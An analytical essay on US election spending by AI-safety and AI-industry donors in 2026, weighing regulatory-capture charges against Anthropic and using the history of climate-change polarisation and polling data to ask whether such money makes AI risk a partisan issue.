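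In October 2026, after Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers, some AI safety advocates accused the company of nearly the opposite of what Sacks had alleged. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

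In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its concern for safety. Anthropic replied that it had been advocating these proposals since June. Hashim links to several critics, including Bores. If the donations were meant to win allies for Anthropic's preferred rules, they failed with the candidate on whom the most money was spent.

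Sacks and Hashim can't both be right about the burden, because a law too weak to restrain Anthropic would hardly crush its smaller rivals. Hashim's account fits the history of AI legislation better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. Anthropic's choices in California followed this pattern. The more realistic danger may therefore be that leading companies obtain rules they find acceptable and use them to replace stricter ones.

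### Motives, truth and donors with no stake

Even proof that Anthropic wanted to profit would not show that AI is safe. Andreessen accepted this principle in 2023. After dividing supporters of regulation into Baptists and Bootleggers, he wrote that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

A rule can also favour large companies and still be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its residents are better off with the rules.

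The people alleging regulatory capture have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. If financial interests are a reason to discount warnings about AI, they are an equally good reason to discount accusations of regulatory capture.

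Many of the donors on the safety side would gain nothing from hampering Anthropic's competitors. The teachers' unions that support Guardrails Alliance do not sell AI models, and neither does Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave to Public First's super PAC. Andreessen tried to include such people by arguing that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". By that reasoning, patients should distrust any paid doctor who warns them about disease. Andreessen's argument also fails to explain why a researcher who only wanted to protect a salary would give away half a million dollars.

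But a donor with no stake can still be useful to a company that has one. In Yandle's story, the Baptists made no money from Sunday closing, but they gave a respectable purpose to a law that benefited bootleggers. Anthropic's first gift supplied a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Its second brought its share to about 40%, assuming nobody else gave in July. Cohen gave to a network whose largest known donor is Anthropic, so the company's critics can easily treat his donation as another contribution to its cause.

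## Did election money help turn climate change into a party issue?

Critics fear that donors could tie AI warnings to one party, even if nobody suspects those donors of seeking a profit, and they cite climate change as an example. Politicians in both American parties once took climate change seriously, but most Republican voters now think the news exaggerates it. The comparison counts against AI safety donors only if election money helped cause that shift.

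Environmental laws used to pass almost without opposition. In *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, Guber (2017) recounts that no senator voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The 1990 amendments passed the House 401 to 25, and one of their sponsors was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican. In 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

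### When the gap opened

Polls about the environment in general go back further than polls about the climate. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* covers some of them, as part of a report by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which mostly studies the future of AI. In the 1970s, according to the article, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think the government spent too little on the environment. The gap closed by the end of the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted more spending. Over the next 20 years, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support hardly changed.

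The main surveys that track opinion on climate change by party start in 1997. That year, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun (Gallup 2021). Gallup's latest figures are in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (March 2026). *Partisan Views* (Resources for the Future 2024) covers a separate series of surveys. The table shows how many percentage points more likely Democrats were than Republicans to agree with each belief.

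| Belief | Gap between the parties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have already begun | none in 1997, 13 in 2001, 37 in 2016, 54 in 2026 | Gallup |
| Humans are the main cause | 20 in 2001, 62 in 2026 | Gallup |
| Warming is happening, and humans are at least partly responsible (average of two questions) | 8 in 1997–98, 30 in 2011, 24–28 from 2012 to 2020, 35 in 2024 | Resources for the Future |

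The parties therefore began to separate on climate in the late 1990s and were far apart by 2011. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) quotes a third set of polls, in which the gap between the parties over human responsibility for climate change has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016.

Both parties contributed to this change. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of Democrats who thought the effects of climate change had begun rose by 36 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 18, so two-thirds of the new gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republicans moved further than Democrats on whether humans are the main cause. Although many Republicans became less convinced, the share of all Americans who thought the effects had begun rose slightly, from 54% in 2001 to 61% in 2026.

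Some of the Republican decline may also come from changes in who identifies as a Republican. Resources for the Future notes that fewer Americans call themselves Republicans than in the 1990s and more call themselves independents. If people who accepted the science were more likely to leave, average acceptance within the party would have fallen even without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

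### Industry money and manufactured doubt

One explanation is that companies that stood to lose from limits on greenhouse gases turned climate change into a party issue. In 1989, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published work by the few scientists who doubted that humans were warming the planet.

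The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap counted the sceptical documents these think tanks published. The first appeared in 1991, and only a handful followed each year until 1996 and 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. The usual arguments were that the science was uncertain and that cutting emissions would hurt the economy. McCright and Dunlap also found that after Republicans won Congress in 1994, congressional committees heard from sceptics about as often as from mainstream scientists. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a literature review, likewise traces organised denial to conservative groups and the energy industry.

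The surge in publications came just before the public began to divide, which fits this explanation well. But the gap kept growing after the coalition disbanded and leading newspapers stopped presenting the basic science as an even debate. The campaign also can't explain by itself why Republicans came to believe the sceptics and Democrats did not, since both could read the same newspapers. Much of the money paid for publicity and research, so a ban on election spending would not have stopped a large part of the campaign.

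### Voters who follow their party

Many political scientists think voters learned what to believe about the climate from politicians. Party leaders show their supporters which side of an issue to take through signals called elite cues, which can change opinion even on subjects that seem deeply personal. Karol (2018) points out in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* that until the mid-1980s, Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to support abortion rights, although Republican leaders had already turned against those rights.

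The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's publicity campaign for the Kyoto Protocol in autumn 1997. The public's overall views did not change, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. The gap between the parties grew only slightly at first, from an average of 9 points in 1997 to 11 in 1998 across seven questions that Resources for the Future tracks.

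Republican voters may have reacted more to the other party's leaders than to their own. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and used software to measure what the news media reported about climate change over the same years. Public scepticism, including among Republican voters, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. They concluded that Republicans had become more sceptical partly because prominent Democrats told them to worry.

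A link over time can mislead, because a hurricane or a new treaty may prompt Democrats to speak and Republicans to object at the same time. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, controlling which party cues they saw. They regard the results as further evidence that the cues themselves changed people's minds.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution both come from a general distrust of science. Tesler found that the amount of political news conservatives received was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted global warming, but had no influence on their views about evolution. Politicians and commentators argued constantly about the climate and rarely about evolution, so conservatives who followed politics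 closely had heard many more reasons to doubt climate scientists than to doubt biologists.

Education had a similar effect. In polls from 2011, Democrats and Republicans with little schooling held similar views on climate change, while educated Democrats were more worried and educated Republicans less worried. Explaining the science more clearly would probably not have closed the gap, because the people best able to follow the explanation disagreed most.

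### An alliance with Democrats

In his report, Heninger puts much of the responsibility on environmentalists. He argues that they and climate scientists allied with Democrats in Congress during the 1980s, above all Al Gore, and made no serious attempt to find an equally prominent Republican. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on the climate until the mid-1990s, so he thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over. Instead, Democrats made proposals that were easy to attack. The Clinton administration's 1993 energy tax exempted favoured industries, and the Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, although the Senate had unanimously rejected that condition months earlier.

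This explanation has the most direct lesson for people who warn about AI, because it concerns choices that advocates could have made differently. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Heninger documents the split but finds little evidence that environmentalists caused it. The reviewer notes that Gore and Clinton were politicians, and that the movement could not have produced "a Republican Al Gore". The reviewer suggests that a clash was inevitable once Congress began to consider policies that would seriously reduce fossil fuel companies' profits, because both sides were strong enough to find a party to represent them.

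Votes in Congress are also evidence against a sudden change around 1990. Karol examined the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Democrats scored higher on average from the start, and a member's party became a steadily stronger predictor of the score from the late 1970s onwards. If politicians were already dividing along party lines while voters in both parties still agreed, environmentalists may have had fewer options in 1990 than Heninger thinks.

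### What the election money was doing

Environmental groups began siding with Democrats in elections long before voters split by party over the environment. In 1976, the League of Conservation Voters called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and Gerald Ford "hopeless" but made no formal endorsement. It endorsed Carter against Ronald Reagan in 1980 and has supported every Democratic presidential nominee since. The Sierra Club, a much older group, joined it in endorsing the Democratic nominee in 1984. By the early 1990s, environmental groups' donations went overwhelmingly to Democrats, according to Karol.

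The public's reaction to the first endorsements should reassure AI safety donors. While the two groups campaigned against Reagan in the 1980s, Republican voters became more supportive of environmental spending and almost caught up with Democrats. Openly supporting one party's candidates was not enough to drive away the other party's voters. The endorsements may have mattered more inside Congress, where Republicans had less and less reason to vote for a cause whose organisers would oppose them anyway. Karol's evidence doesn't show whether the groups alienated Republicans or gave up on them after they had stopped supporting environmental measures.

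Companies on the other side also moved towards one party. In 1990, oil and gas producers gave 62% of their donations to Republicans and coal companies gave 59%. That was already unusual, because Democrats had controlled the House for decades and donors who want access tend to support whoever is in power. Banks, by comparison, split their money almost evenly. Energy donors then moved overwhelmingly to the Republicans and did not return to their earlier split when Democrats won Congress back in 2006.

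The first very large sums on the climate side came from Tom Steyer, a hedge fund billionaire. He founded NextGen Climate in 2013 and put about $74 million into the 2014 elections, most of it through the group's super PAC. Without adjusting for inflation, that is close to what all AI super PACs together spent on races for Congress in 2026. NextGen campaigned for Democrats in seven main races. They won Senate seats in New Hampshire and Michigan and the governorship of Pennsylvania, but lost Senate races in Iowa and Colorado and governor's races in Florida and Maine. Steyer spent about $90 million more on the 2016 elections. The League of Conservation Voters' spending also reached tens of millions of dollars in the 2010s.

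The parties had already split by the time Steyer's money arrived. The average gap in the Resources for the Future surveys had reached 30 points in 2011, and by 2013 more than 70 points separated Democrats and Republicans in Congress on the League's scale of 0 to 100. Republican politicians also knew that accepting the science was politically dangerous. Guber writes that when Mitt Romney, who became the party's presidential nominee in 2012, said he believed in the basic science of climate change, people warned him that this was "political suicide".

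The surveys differ on what happened next. In the Resources for the Future series, the gap stayed between 24 and 28 points from 2012 to 2020, slightly below its earlier peak, although Steyer was spending heavily for much of that time. In Gallup's polls, the gap over whether the effects had begun grew from 37 points in 2016 to 53 in 2021. Donald Trump, who called global warming a "hoax", was president for most of those five years, and his words reached far more Republicans than NextGen's advertising did.

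Even if green election money had caused all the growth in Gallup's partisan gap since 2016, it would explain less than a third of the current 54-point gap. The money might also have caused some of the growth between 2014 and 2016, but it can't have caused the division that already existed among voters and politicians before it was spent.

The fossil fuel industry's money is more likely to have mattered, because its donations leaned Republican before the public divided and shifted further that way as the division grew. The partisan gap on the seven questions that Resources for the Future tracks rose from 15 points in 2007 to 31 in 2013, and the *Citizens United* decision freed corporate spending during that period, in 2010. However, much of the increase may have come before the decision, and Barack Obama's attempt to pass a climate law in 2009 and 2010 gave Republicans another reason to take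 sides.

### Whether the lesson is overdrawn

Some people in AI safety think their colleagues make too much of the climate example. In 2022, when the parties were already far apart, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. It provided about $370 billion for energy and climate measures, and no Republican voted for it. Solar panels and batteries also became so cheap that many companies and households bought them regardless of politics. If a divided country can still make progress, advocates might reasonably accept division in exchange for one party's full support.

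Heninger disagrees in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*. He counted major American environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found many more from the 1960s to the 1980s than afterwards. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Public support did not grow to compensate. Heninger also measured how often words appeared in books, and found that attention to subjects such as acid rain and deforestation peaked in the early 1990s and then declined.

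His count of laws is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers laws on pollution, waste and endangered species, most of which the Environmental Protection Agency administers, but none devoted to the climate. A drop after 1990 could also mean that Congress had already dealt with the easier problems, or that the parties disagreed about nearly everything. The treaties are also mixed evidence. Democrats joined Republicans in the unanimous Senate vote against Kyoto's terms, so party conflict can't be the main reason that treaty failed.

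Heninger's argument about stability is much stronger. A party that passes a law alone can expect the other party to dismantle it. Bill Clinton's administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump left it, and Joe Biden rejoined. In 2025, Republicans in Congress repealed many of the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that Trump's second administration has again withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions.

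This instability could be worse for AI than for the climate. If a government abandons its climate policy for four years, emissions rise and a later government has more work to do. But if the catastrophic-risk warnings are right and a government abandons AI safeguards while companies are building the most dangerous systems, a later government may be unable to correct the mistake. Cheap technology has also made climate policy less dependent on political agreement. AI safety might benefit in the same way if companies found cheap safety methods, but would otherwise depend on laws that survive a change of president.

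Evidence from other countries gives a different reason for doubt. Heninger cites a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 wealthy countries whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. Seven countries had no significant gap between left and right, including France and South Korea, where politics is otherwise about as divided as in the United States. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. But someone can agree to make such changes while opposing a carbon tax.

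Six of the seven countries (France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) also produce almost no oil or gas, so they have no large domestic industry with a reason to fight climate policy. Britain is the exception. Heninger's argument leaves this out. Guber suggests that division may be a wider trend among rich democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, and describes a particularly deep division in Australia, a major coal exporter. This supports the LessWrong reviewer's theory of a clash of interests. The comparison is discouraging for AI, since the United States has the world's most valuable AI companies.

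Britain caps campaign spending, so it is also a useful test of the role of election money. Its main parties supported the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008. Guber found that this agreement was already weakening in the following decade, and in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the act. The caps did not prevent the split, though it came later than in the United States and may never become as wide.

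### Cause, accelerator or symptom

Money and party positions are correlated in the American figures, so researchers need a way to tell which comes first. *Campaign contributions, partisan politics, and environmental polarization in the US Congress* (Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens, 2025) uses close elections to do this. A district where a Republican barely won is probably very similar to one where a Republican barely lost, so a later difference between the two members' donors is likely to result from their party.

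Lueck and colleagues found that electing a Republican instead of a Democrat increased the importance of donations from industries that oppose environmental rules by 96% in the House and 70% in the Senate. Much of the money is therefore a result of the party divide, since companies give to members whose party already tends to agree with them. Members of both parties who depended more on these donors voted less often for environmental bills, and Republicans who relied on them less were more likely to break with their party. Donations may have changed votes, but it is equally possible that companies rewarded members who would have voted the same way without the money.

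Karol compared senators from states that had elected one Democrat and one Republican, and found that the two disagreed about the environment roughly as much as senators in general. They represented the same voters, so differences between states can't explain why they voted differently. Karol thinks each senator was responding to a different coalition of activists, interest groups and primary voters. Donors belong to those coalitions, and once each party had chosen its side, their money probably helped keep its members from changing position. The money would then have widened the division rather than started it, although nobody has measured by how much.

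The climate record does not show what happens when advocates fund candidates in both parties, as the Public First network does. NextGen supported Democrats, and the League's support went increasingly to Democrats. If Merkley and Stecula are right, AI safety donors have more to fear from a warning that only Democratic politicians repeat than from the size of their own gifts. But donors can't separate the two risks completely, because their money pays for ads, and an ad that praises a Democrat for standing up to polluters also sends Republicans a partisan signal.

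## Is AI risk becoming a party issue, and is spending a cause?

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2025. Leading the Future launched two months later, and by autumn 2026 Democrats were clearly the more worried party. The parties were already moving in opposite directions at the time of the survey, so Leading the Future's spending did not start the shift.

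Republican concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Democratic concern happened to overtake Republican concern in the month of the 2025 survey. If both trends had continued at the same rate, Democrats would have been about eight points more concerned than Republicans by mid-2026, even without super PAC spending. These shifts are not visible in the national average, which was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

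### The party gap in 2026

People can vote against a data centre, worry about AI in general or support AI regulation without expecting a catastrophe. Polls on general concern, regulation and catastrophic risk therefore need separate treatment.

Two universities polled people about regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on an online panel of about 1,300 people, surveyed in late winter and again in summer. Two other polls were taken in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports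 a poll from the week before.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
| "Very concerned" about AI | March 2026 | 49% | 28% | 21 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
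| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 29 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The jump from 1 point to more than 20 exaggerates the change, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's gap is largely in how strongly people are concerned. Another 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats were "somewhat concerned", and including them shrinks the gap to 11 points. Pew also counts independents who lean towards a party with that party, while Quinnipiac lists independents separately, which tends to make the parties look further apart. This difference in counting can't fully explain the jump, since Annenberg also counts leaners with their party and still found a gap of 22 points.

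The parties are still much closer on AI than on climate change, where Gallup's widest partisan gaps exceed 50 points. More than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation, so they differ from Democrats mainly in how strongly they feel.

The parties hardly differ on some questions. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. On other subjects, answers followed older party lines. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm, and Republicans on economic growth and competition with China.

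Support for independent safety standards must also cross party lines. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Republicans make up somewhat more than a quarter of adults, so even if every opponent were a Republican, about two-thirds of the party would not oppose the standards.

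### Belief in extinction

Fear of extinction is the closest to what a catastrophic-risk warning is meant to produce, and the ideological divide over it is new. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried that AI would wipe out humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals. Ideology overlaps heavily with party but is not identical to it. When YouGov asked more broadly about any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

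Almost all of the change came from liberals, while conservatives stayed where they were. If safety donors had made conservatives distrust the warnings, conservative concern would probably have fallen. The figures can't rule out that conservatives would have become more worried too if the warnings had come from people they trusted.

Much of the change may also be very recent. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. The data are from October 2025, according to a longer report on the study by Travis M., after Leading the Future was founded but before it attacked Alex Bores. The study averaged 16 worries, so it could easily have missed a partisan division over one of them.

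Question wording matters here as much as party does. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a higher share than YouGov found even among liberals. Given a choice, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% can therefore include people who fear terrorists using chatbots but don't accept the warning about loss of control.

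### Neither party owns the issue

Voters can't sort by party on an issue unless they know which side is theirs, and many don't know this about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the subject.

Another poll from the same week appears to contradict this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. But AP-NORC offered "neither" as a choice, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer that they saw no difference. Quinnipiac also interviewed only registered voters, who favoured Democrats on all seven issues in the poll. AI had the largest share who chose neither party or had no opinion, at 29%. In April, Fox News (2026)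 had found Democrats ahead on AI by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. The Democratic lead may have grown over the summer, or it may only reflect a good year for Democrats.

### What party leaders do

President Trump has sided with the industry. He has opposed slowing down AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, and in 2025 he pushed to stop states from regulating it. Two-thirds of adults disapprove of how he handles AI.

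Republicans in Congress have not always followed him. In summer 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI laws (Tech Brew, 2025). When the idea returned that autumn, Republicans split openly. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, insisted that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's main AI adviser represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have also called for limits on AI.

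Republican opposition to preemption is only weak evidence that these politicians believe in catastrophic risk. Greene's argument was about states' rights, and it would apply equally to a federal ban on state laws unrelated to AI. Ted Cruz's reaction to Coxon's post is better evidence, and so is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat wrote together. A similar joint bill on climate change would have been hard to imagine in 2015.

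On climate change, members of Congress began dividing along party lines while their voters still agreed. On AI, voters seem to have divided first, or to have responded to the president rather than to Congress.

Democrats have strong reasons to make AI their own issue. Weigel observed in November 2025 that Democrats had just won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, often by demanding that data centres pay more for their electricity. Attacking the industry let them use familiar themes about billionaires and the cost of living. Senator Chris Murphy told him, "The AI industry controls this White House." Democrats will run Congress from January 2027, so they will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but the president opposes slowing AI down. If they present AI safeguards mainly as resistance to Trump, Republican voters will receive the kind of cue that Merkley and Stecula linked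 to doubts about climate change.

### Did the money arrive in time to be a cause?

One part of the partisan division, over trust in the government to regulate AI, predates the super PACs. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the parties had switched positions, with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats expressing little or no confidence, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Republicans were already more trusting in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Voters' trust in the government on AI followed the party in the White House, as it does on many subjects.

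Trust in AI companies is harder to explain this way. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did. The super PACs launched between the two surveys, but Trump's second term also began in that period, with technology executives visible among his guests and advisers. Republicans have also stopped warming to the industry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

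The Annenberg panel is the best available check on the effect of the spending, because 1,241 people answered the same questions before and after much of it. Between the end of the first round on 20 March and the start of the second on 16 June, AI money in the New York primary grew from under $3 million to most of its final total of at least $21 million. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, and the share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%, so the gap narrowed from 24 points to 22.

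The panel included about 500 Republicans and 650 Democrats, too few to reliably detect a widening of several points in the gap between the parties. The question was also about regulation, so belief that AI could cause extinction may have shifted differently. But the result is what one would expect if few voters knew about the spending, as the April poll on Leading the Future suggested.

### How spending could still sort the issue

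Political spending could slowly divide the parties on AI risk, because some politicians and journalists pay attention to who the donors are. Many of the people who fund AI safety, such as Moskovitz and the founders of Guardrails Alliance, come from Democratic circles. A Republican legislator who looks up who funds a safety campaign will recognise people who usually fund campaigns against Republicans.

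Heavy spending in one party's primaries could also affect how candidates present AI safety. A candidate in a Manhattan primary has to explain it to Democrats. Bores told Weigel that he would stand up to the industry on behalf of workers, children and the environment. A Republican who first hears about AI safety in those terms may reasonably take it for part of an ordinary Democratic platform. However, few Republicans saw the ads in Manhattan, and the contest did not set the parties against each other, since it was between two Democrats who both supported the RAISE Act. Republicans are more likely to get that impression from national news coverage of the race.

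Opponents can also use the donations to attack the candidates who receive them. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future described Bores to Weigel as a tool of the effective altruism movement. In a Republican primary, a rival could point out that the candidate's backers include staff of a company that David Sacks accused of "fear-mongering". A few attacks like this might persuade other Republicans to refuse money from AI safety donors or to avoid talking about AI risk. Party positions would then harden even if ordinary voters never learned who had funded the candidates.

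The Public First network has tried to prevent this by having separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, but it has not divided its money evenly. Of the $23.3 million it spent in 14 races, about $13 million supported Bores and $600,000 opposed a Republican in Colorado, so at least 58% helped Democrats. It spent $1.2 million, or 5%, supporting Rhett Marques and Pete Ricketts, the two Republicans it backed in races that were competitive in November.

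A fairer measure might leave out New York, where the network was responding to an attack on Bores, a Democrat. Without that race, Republicans' share would be between 12% and 94%, so the programme could be either lopsided or balanced. Most outsiders will not make this adjustment, because the New York race is the one they have heard of.

Leading the Future's spending could also make AI risk a party issue. The group funds both parties, but its main demand matches the president's. Republican voters could learn from it, or from pro-Trump groups such as Innovation Council Action, that their side favors light regulation, regardless of what the safety donors do.

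### Can advocates prevent sorting?

Some people in AI safety argue that agreement between the parties will last only if someone works to maintain it. They expect opponents of AI legislation to keep trying to divide the parties, because a divided Congress rarely passes laws. On this view, climate campaigners had a message with universal appeal but still lost Republican support, partly because they took up many other left-wing causes. People who warn about AI should therefore find champions in both parties, give each side its own reasons to care, and say nothing in public about housing, immigration or the Middle East. They have to engage in some politics because they want governments to pass laws and sign treaties, but giving opinions on unrelated issues would drive listeners away without helping their case on AI.

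Election spending is hard to reconcile with this advice. A donor can support a bill that deals only with AI, but a candidate also has positions on abortion, taxes and other issues. By helping Ricketts, a conservative senator, the Public First network also helped the rest of his programme, and the same was true of Bores. Giving to both parties may balance these side effects overall, but a voter who loathes one of the candidates may still resent the donors for supporting that candidate.

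The opposing view is that advocates' conduct makes little difference. In a two-party system, politicians use any issue voters care about to distinguish themselves, especially in primaries, where the most committed supporters choose the candidates. On this view, AI will divide the parties once it becomes prominent enough. People who hold it would rather keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and pass bipartisan bills while few voters are watching. By that reasoning, even a perfectly balanced advertising campaign does harm if it makes AI more prominent.

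AI is still a low priority for most voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If the parties divide over AI because it becomes prominent, there is still time for bipartisan bills. But the gap between the parties in general concern about AI had already passed 20 points in March, which is hard to explain if AI is not yet prominent. Prominence among politically attentive people may be enough to start the division.

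Data centres are a better test of whether an issue must divide the parties once it becomes prominent, because they became a major election issue in 2026. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties shrank slightly, from 18 points to 15, as the subject became more heated. But a few months may be too short for voters to sort by party. People can also see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bills for themselves, whereas they have no direct experience of extinction and so have to rely more on leaders they trust.

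Several observations could show which view is closer to the truth:

- **Local differences.** Republicans in Nebraska and in Alabama's 2nd District could see a group that favours AI safeguards support one of their own candidates. If advocates can maintain agreement, these voters should have stayed more open to regulation than similar Republicans elsewhere. If prominence decides the matter, they should have moved with the rest of their party.
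- **Other countries.** If supporters of Britain's parties also drift apart over AI as the subject becomes prominent, despite the caps on campaign spending there, large donations can't be necessary for sorting.
- **Timing.** Pollsters could ask the same question every month and record each respondent's party. A jump after a speech by the president would point to party leaders, while a jump after news about donors, mainly among people who had heard it, would point to money.
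- **Votes in the new Congress.** If Republicans who received safety money keep sponsoring AI bills with Democrats while their colleagues stop, the donations may have helped to hold the parties together. Researchers would have to compare them with Republicans who held the same views beforehand, since the network presumably chose candidates who already agreed with it.

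## What happens if people worried about catastrophe stay out of elections?

Donors who stay out of elections avoid any damage their gifts might do to their credibility, but other people will still spend on AI policy. Leading the Future announced its first $100 million before the Public First network existed. In *The Flood*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht expects plenty of money in the field "even if every last safetyist abstains". If only the industry spent, members of Congress might become afraid to vote for an AI safety law, and it would matter much less whether the public believed the warnings.

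### How a few races can change many votes

People who fear this outcome usually point to the crypto network Fairshake, which spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Someone familiar with Fairshake's approach told the *New Yorker* that it would help pro-crypto politicians, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

Fairshake concentrated its attacks on a few critics of crypto. Hardly any voters cared about crypto, so many of its ads didn't mention it and attacked the candidate on something else. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. When a critic lost, other politicians couldn't tell how much the ads had contributed, but they could see that the industry had money left and was willing to use it. The easiest way to avoid an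 attack was to keep quiet about crypto or vote with the industry.

Attack ads can deter politicians from criticising an industry even when they don't decide the race. In early 2024, Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. She came third in the primary, about 16 points behind the runner-up, so she would probably have lost anyway. But she had criticised the industry and her career in Congress was over, so other politicians could conclude that criticising it was risky.

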